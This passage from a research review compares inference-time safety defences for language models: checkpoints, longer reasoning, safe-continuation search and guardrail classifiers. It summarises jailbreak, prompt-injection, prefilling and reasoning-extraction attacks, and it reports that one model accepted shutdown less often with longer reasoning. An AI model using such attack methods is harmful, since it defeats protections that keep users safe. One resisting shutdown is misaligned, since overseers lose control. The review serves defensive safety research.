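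Checking every request at least once would limit the damage when the predictor wrongly predicts zero rounds, but it would give up most of the time saved on Llama, where the predictor was faster than a single fixed check. If the operator can run only one check, the final check suggested in the paper's introduction has the advantage of covering the whole answer.

Retraining the predictor on live traffic can make its mistakes permanent. *Smart Model Routing* warns that a router's own decisions bias the data it later learns from. An answer that gets no checks produces no flags, so it enters the new training data as one that needed no checks. An operator could break this loop by running full checks on a random sample of the requests with a predicted count of zero. Sampling 1% of 100,000 such requests a day would give 1,000 audited answers. If one unchecked answer in 10,000 were harmful, the audit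 would find about one every ten days, while roughly ten a day reached users.

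## Longer reasoning and separate safety models as alternatives

The computation that goes into critiques and checkpoints could instead go into longer reasoning before the answer, a search over many possible answers, or a second model that only judges safety.

### More reasoning before the answer

*Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, OpenAI, January 2025) measured how longer reasoning affected the success of attacks on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. The researchers changed only how much reasoning they requested. They didn't train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

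In the simplest test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker might fill the block with worked examples that all end in the answer 42. Longer blocks made the attack succeed more often, but at any fixed length its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Some attacks needed a little reasoning to work. When the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, the success rate rose and then fell with more reasoning, probably because the model has to work out the attacker's pattern before following it.

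Longer reasoning also helped against a fixed collection of jailbreaks. The researchers combined 60 forbidden questions from StrongREJECT with 35 published jailbreaks and scored each answer for safety. For each question, they averaged only the worst tenth of the scores (three to four answers) to approximate an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best. This average rose almost steadily as the model reasoned more.

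Longer reasoning by the o1 models made hardly any difference against an attacker that adapted. The attacker was another language model, which had up to 25 attempts at each forbidden topic and received a description of how its previous attempts had failed. It consistently succeeded within a few attempts.

### Why ambiguity matters

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity about what counts as harm. The attacking model usually began by removing the harmful purpose from the request. For example, it rewrote a question about how to keep online searches about a suicide plan private as a request for an educational comparison of privacy technologies. The grader compared the answer with the original question, so it could count ordinary privacy advice as a successful attack. The o1 models' own policy allows such advice, so longer reasoning about the rewritten request gives no grounds for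 refusing it.

They also ran the attacking model against a set of unambiguous rules. More reasoning did lower the attacker's success rate under those rules, so its ability to adapt can't be the whole explanation. But the researchers illustrate the ambiguity only with examples and don't count how many of the successful attacks obtained something harmful.

Their account also implies a limit on what longer reasoning can do. To respond safely, a model must distinguish instructions from data. There must also be a policy, and the model must know it and apply it to unfamiliar cases. Longer reasoning helps only with applying the policy. This fits the revision experiments in which a specific criterion, such as the relevant articles of a penal code, worked better than a general request to remove harm.

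Human attackers provided a test that depends less on an automated grader. Forty red-teamers, people who look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it, tried to make o1-preview break its policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They didn't know which of five reasoning levels they were facing, and expert judges decided whether an attack had worked. The red-teamers collected 20 successful attacks at each level, and the researchers then tried each attack at the other four levels:

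| Reasoning level | Average attempts per success | Success rate per attempt | Attacks from other levels that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 11.0 | 9.1% | 36% |
| 2 | 16.8 | 6.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6.4% | 21% |
| 4 | 15.9 | 6.3% | 20% |
| 5 (highest) | 22.6 | 4.4% | 19% |

The success rate per attempt is 1 divided by the average number of attempts per success, so it roughly halved from the lowest level to the highest. Twenty successes per level are too few to distinguish the middle three levels. Assuming every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, a gap as large as the one between the lowest and highest levels would arise by chance only 2–4% of the time.

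The comparison on transferred attacks is slightly unfair because the lowest level was tested on attacks that had worked at higher levels, while the highest level was tested on attacks that had worked at lower ones. That difference could explain some of the fall from 36% to 19%.

Halving the success rate per attempt gives limited protection against a persistent attacker. At these rates, the chance that at least one of 30 independent attempts succeeds would be 94% at the lowest level and 74% at the highest. By comparison, a single checkpoint in the tests by Phan and colleagues cut the success rate of prefilled HEx-PHI attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by a factor of seven. However, those attacks were fixed in advance, and human red-teamers might have found ways around the checkpoint.

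### Refusals in open reasoning models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the experiment on 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, including models from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families. They controlled the length of the reasoning directly, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model reached its limit, the software ended the reasoning and added "Final Answer:". If a model stopped early, the software added "Wait," to make it continue.

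More reasoning helped against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document the model processes. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of such instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. It also kept secrets in its prompt from users in about 80% of attempts, up from 60%. But more reasoning did not change how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 kinds of harm, whether it reasoned for 100 tokens or 16,000.

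Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for reasoning to help. Another possible explanation is that the harmful-request test included no written policy. In the other two tests, the prompt contained an explicit rule, such as an instruction not to follow other instructions in the document, and Wu and colleagues credit that rule for the improvement. Repeating the harmful-request test with a policy in the prompt would show whether longer reasoning helps once the model has a rule to apply.

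In either case, 16,000 tokens is a lot of computation for no increase in refusals. It is more than eight times the 1,900 tokens needed for a 300-token answer with four revision rounds in the first section's example. But this compares only the amount of computation, because nobody ran revision rounds on these models and requests.

The o1 models date from 2024, and the open models that Wu and colleagues tested are from 2025 or earlier. Newer training methods could teach models to use their reasoning to apply a safety policy, so refusal rates in current models may not stay flat as reasoning gets longer. An operator can check this by running the same harmful requests at each reasoning setting, along with borderline harmless ones to measure over-refusal. The test needs to include the adaptive attack, because o1 did much better against the fixed jailbreaks.

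### When users can read the reasoning

Some services show the user the model's reasoning, and anyone who runs an open model can read it. A model can then work out the steps of a harmful task in its reasoning, refuse in its answer, and still have given the user the steps. Wu and colleagues express the risk with a formula. If every token of reasoning has at least a probability p of being harmful, whatever came before it, then over L tokens

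probability of at least one harmful token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance that some token is harmful is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The tokens don't have to be independent, but the minimum has to hold at every step. That is doubtful, because once a model starts refusing, it may write thousands more tokens with almost no chance of harm. A single token is also rarely harmful in itself, since a word like "explosive" appears in refusals as well as in recipes. Without these assumptions, we can conclude only that showing more text can't lower the chance that some of it is harmful.

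The measured effect is still large. When Wu and colleagues judged only the reasoning, the share of harmful requests handled safely fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning limit rose. For prompt injection, the share handled safely by one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20%. Wu and colleagues consider the prompt injection result less worrying in practice, because someone who plants instructions in a document usually wants to change what the model finally does, and the final answers became safer.

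Hiding the reasoning removes most, but not all, of the problem for harmful requests. In a public red-teaming competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Some models also call outside tools while they reason, and a harmful call takes effect even if the reasoning is hidden. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools in their reasoning. A Phi model avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with 100 tokens, but only about 87% with 8,000.

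An operator who shows the reasoning could run checkpoints on it, but checking every 32 tokens would mean 500 checks over 16,000 tokens of reasoning. If the model rereads the text from the start each time, it processes about 4 million tokens in total. Putting the question after the text reduces this to about 7,500. False alarms would probably be more common than in ordinary answers, because a model reasoning about why a request is dangerous has to mention the danger.

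### Which models benefit from more computation

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *GET RICH OR DIE SCALING* that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust. They argue that a model has to make sense of an attacked input before it can apply a safety rule to it. Training on attacked examples gives it that ability, and extra computation then helps it apply the rule.

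They tested the idea on models that read images. An attacking program altered an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as that a football is a cube. To add computation, they put a defensive instruction in the prompt and repeated its key part up to five times. The attack then needed an average of 63 steps instead of 25 against a model with extensive training on attacked images. Against a model without such training, it needed 7.4 steps instead of 6.2.

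A second experiment used step-by-step reasoning, which is closer to what o1 does, and the contrast was weaker. Reasoning raised accuracy on 200 attacked images by 11 percentage points for the most robust model and by 6.5 points for the least robust. McDonald and colleagues count the smaller gain as no benefit because it missed their strict threshold for statistical significance, but the two gains differ by only nine images.

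None of these tests involved harmful requests, and checkpoints don't show the same pattern. In experiments by Phan and colleagues, one check reduced the success rate of prefilled HEx-PHI attacks on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 89.4% to 14.0%, a relative fall of 84%. The relative fall for the safety-trained version was 86%. On the language-game attack, the base model gained far more from the checks than the safety-trained one. A critic that only chooses between two words may need less prior robustness than a model that must follow a written rule while under attack.

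### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant statements about probabilities to simple questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of them correctly without extended reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% with long reasoning, which kept returning to the irrelevant numbers.

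DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell further, from 70% to 30%, on questions with five irrelevant statements. This compares the shortest and longest of five answers to the same question, so it doesn't show that length caused the mistakes, because a model may write more when it has already made a mistake. The result for Claude Opus 4 is better evidence, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves.

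The same doubt applies to one finding on the o1 models. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases of typical length. Zaremba and colleagues found that in these long cases the model had often become stuck in unproductive loops. Very long reasoning on a request may therefore be a warning sign, even if a higher setting is safer on average. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less than usual.

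Gema and colleagues included 15 safety tests made up of questions about a model's attitudes and choices. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and hardly changed for DeepSeek R1. Results on most of the other safety tests were flat or noisy, so with this many tests and several models, a single clear trend could be a coincidence. None of the tests included requests for harmful content. Wu and colleagues found flat refusal rates, which give no sign that longer reasoning makes models more compliant.

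### Searching for a safe continuation

The software can also have the model write many answers and keep the safest. In the simplest version, best-of-N sampling, the model writes N complete answers. A reward model, a separate network trained to score text, rates each one for safety, and the user receives the one with the best score. Tree search also scores unfinished answers to drop bad ones early. Beam search, for example, keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each with several candidate tokens, and keeps the highest-scoring results.

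In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that best-of-N makes better use of computation than tree search for safety, whereas the reverse is often true in mathematics and similar fields. They attacked Llama 3 8B by prefilling ten tokens of a harmful answer, and used a 1-billion-parameter version of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as the reward model. With about 90 trillion arithmetic operations, best-of-N reduced the attack success rate to around 50%, compared with around 70% for beam search and around 80% for Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing one.

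Beam search runs the reward model many more times than best-of-N, which needs only one call per answer. If beam search keeps four partial answers and considers 20 next tokens for each, an ordinary reward model that gives one score per call must run 80 times to choose each token, or 2,560 times for a 32-token answer. When Qiu and colleagues let beam search explore four extensions instead of two, the attack success rate fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but the computation rose from 122 trillion operations to 320 trillion.

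Their method, Saffron-1, uses a reward model that scores every possible next token in a single call. In the example, the search would then need four calls per token, or 128 for the whole answer. To train this model, they had Llama Guard score 4 million partial texts. If s is a partial text, a is the token that follows it in the training data, R is Llama Guard's score and M is the new model's prediction, training minimises

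(M(s)ₐ − R(sa))²

Only the token that actually came next counts towards the error, so they didn't have to score all the alternatives. The predictions are unreliable for tokens that never occur in the training texts, and the search excludes them.

For the same amount of computation, Saffron-1 reduced the success rate of prefilled HEx-PHI attacks from 89.7% to 40.9%, compared with 58.2% for best-of-N and 75.8% for beam search. The results also improved with the search width, the number of partial answers it keeps:

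| Search width | None | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 89.7% | 82.7% | 74.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 49.7% | 38.2% | 33.6% |

Each doubling of the width lowered the rate by about eight percentage points on average. This benefit had not levelled off by width 64, whereas the benefit of self-critique often levels off after the first rounds. However, each further gain of that size requires doubling the width again.

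A third of the attacks still succeeded at the greatest width. With one checkpoint on a similar model, 11.1% succeeded. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Phan and colleagues prefilled the answers differently and let them run to 512 tokens instead of 32. A search is also likely to stop fewer attacks because it has to return one of the continuations it has found, even if all of them score badly, whereas the software behind a checkpoint can substitute a refusal. An operator who already runs a safety classifier could combine the two by refusing whenever the best score is too low.

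Searching may give the user a more useful reply. In one example, a user asked which drug to use for suicide, and Saffron-1's answer offered support and suggested a crisis hotline. A model trained to resist prefilling began 77% of its answers with the same refusal sentence. But Qiu and colleagues selected these examples by hand and didn't measure helpfulness. Saffron-1's reward model also works with only one way of dividing text into tokens, so a main model with a different vocabulary needs a new reward model.

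### Guardrail models

A guardrail model is a separate model that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Phan and colleagues compared their checkpoints with six guardrails on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Some, such as Prompt Guard, read only the request, while others, such as Llama Guard, read the whole exchange. Each guardrail judged the undefended model's output once.

The comparison covers six collections of harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. The table counts, for each guardrail, on how many of these 14 tests each side let through less harm when the checkpoints continued to the end of the answer:

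| Guardrail | Checkpoints better | Guardrail better | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| PSA Detector | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Prompt Guard | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama Guard | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Granite Guardian | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| ShieldGemma | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Checkpoints easily beat most of the guardrails but only roughly matched NemoGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Phan and colleagues describe their method as slightly ahead of NemoGuard on the six collections of requests, with three wins, two losses and one tie. Their own percentages, however, show two wins, three losses and one tie. On the eight jailbreaks, each side won three and they tied on two.

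Several of these wins are small. On GCG, three of 520 attacks succeeded against NemoGuard (0.58%) and six against the checkpoints (1.15%). The larger differences do not consistently favour either defence, so neither is clearly safer overall. NemoGuard let through 3% of JailbreakBench requests, compared with 9% for the checkpoints, but 6.4% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 1.0%.

The comparison depends heavily on the number of checkpoints. NemoGuard did better than a single check on nine tests, worse on three and equally well on two. With eight checks, the tally of wins, losses and ties was the same as with no limit on checks. A single early check is therefore a poor substitute for a good guardrail, mainly because jailbreaks such as CodeChameleon and DeepInception often get past the check.

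The guardrails that read only requests succeeded against different attacks. Prompt Guard stopped every CodeChameleon attack, while the checkpoints let through 31.5%. But it lowered the success rate of prefilled HEx-PHI attacks only from 34.9% to 34.6%, while the checkpoints lowered it to 7.9%. A CodeChameleon request looks unusual because it contains encrypted text and a decryption routine, whereas the request in a prefilled attack may be plainly worded.

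Using both would therefore make sense. An attack would have to get past both defences, so the combined success rate on any test couldn't exceed the lower of the two separate rates. Phan and colleagues didn't test any combinations, but Prompt Guard plus checkpoints would have stopped all the CodeChameleon attacks, and the highest remaining jailbreak rate would have been at most 17.4%, for PAIR.

The combination might also produce more false alarms. Prompt Guard might, for example, block a programmer's legitimate question about decryption. Phan and colleagues report ordinary task scores for the checkpoints but not for any guardrail, so the comparison has no data on false alarms from guardrails.

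### Memory and time

Phan and colleagues' main argument against guardrails is that they take up memory. Llama Guard has 8 billion parameters, so adding it to a model of the same size roughly doubles the memory needed, and adding it to a 3-billion-parameter model more than triples it. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen in the comparison, it adds about 57% to the memory for the weights. The argument doesn't apply to small guardrails such as Prompt Guard, which has 86 million parameters and would add less than 1% to the Qwen model's memory. Several copies of the main model can also share one guardrail, which spreads its memory over more users.

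The running-time comparison is less settled. Phan and colleagues argue that their method is faster because it can stop as soon as it detects harm, while a guardrail waits for the complete answer, but they don't report running times for the guardrails. Early stopping also saves time only on harmful answers, which are rare in ordinary traffic, and an operator could run a guardrail on unfinished answers too.

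A rough estimate is possible, since the computation needed to read a token grows in proportion to the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter guardrail reads a 512-token answer once. If the 14-billion-parameter Qwen rereads its draft from the start at each of 16 checks, it processes 4,352 tokens, which takes about 15 times as much computation as the guardrail. If the software instead adds a 15-token question after the draft and reuses the stored results, the 16 checks process only 240 tokens and need slightly less computation than the guardrail. (These figures leave out the request, which the guardrail may also have to read.)

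Which defence uses less computation therefore depends on where the question is placed, which Phan and colleagues leave open. An operator with limited computer memory and an efficient implementation has good reason to prefer checkpoints. An operator who already runs a strong guardrail for several models would gain little by replacing it, but could add checkpoints for attacks such as ReNeLLM, which succeeded 21.4% of the time against NemoGuard and 13.2% against the checkpoints.
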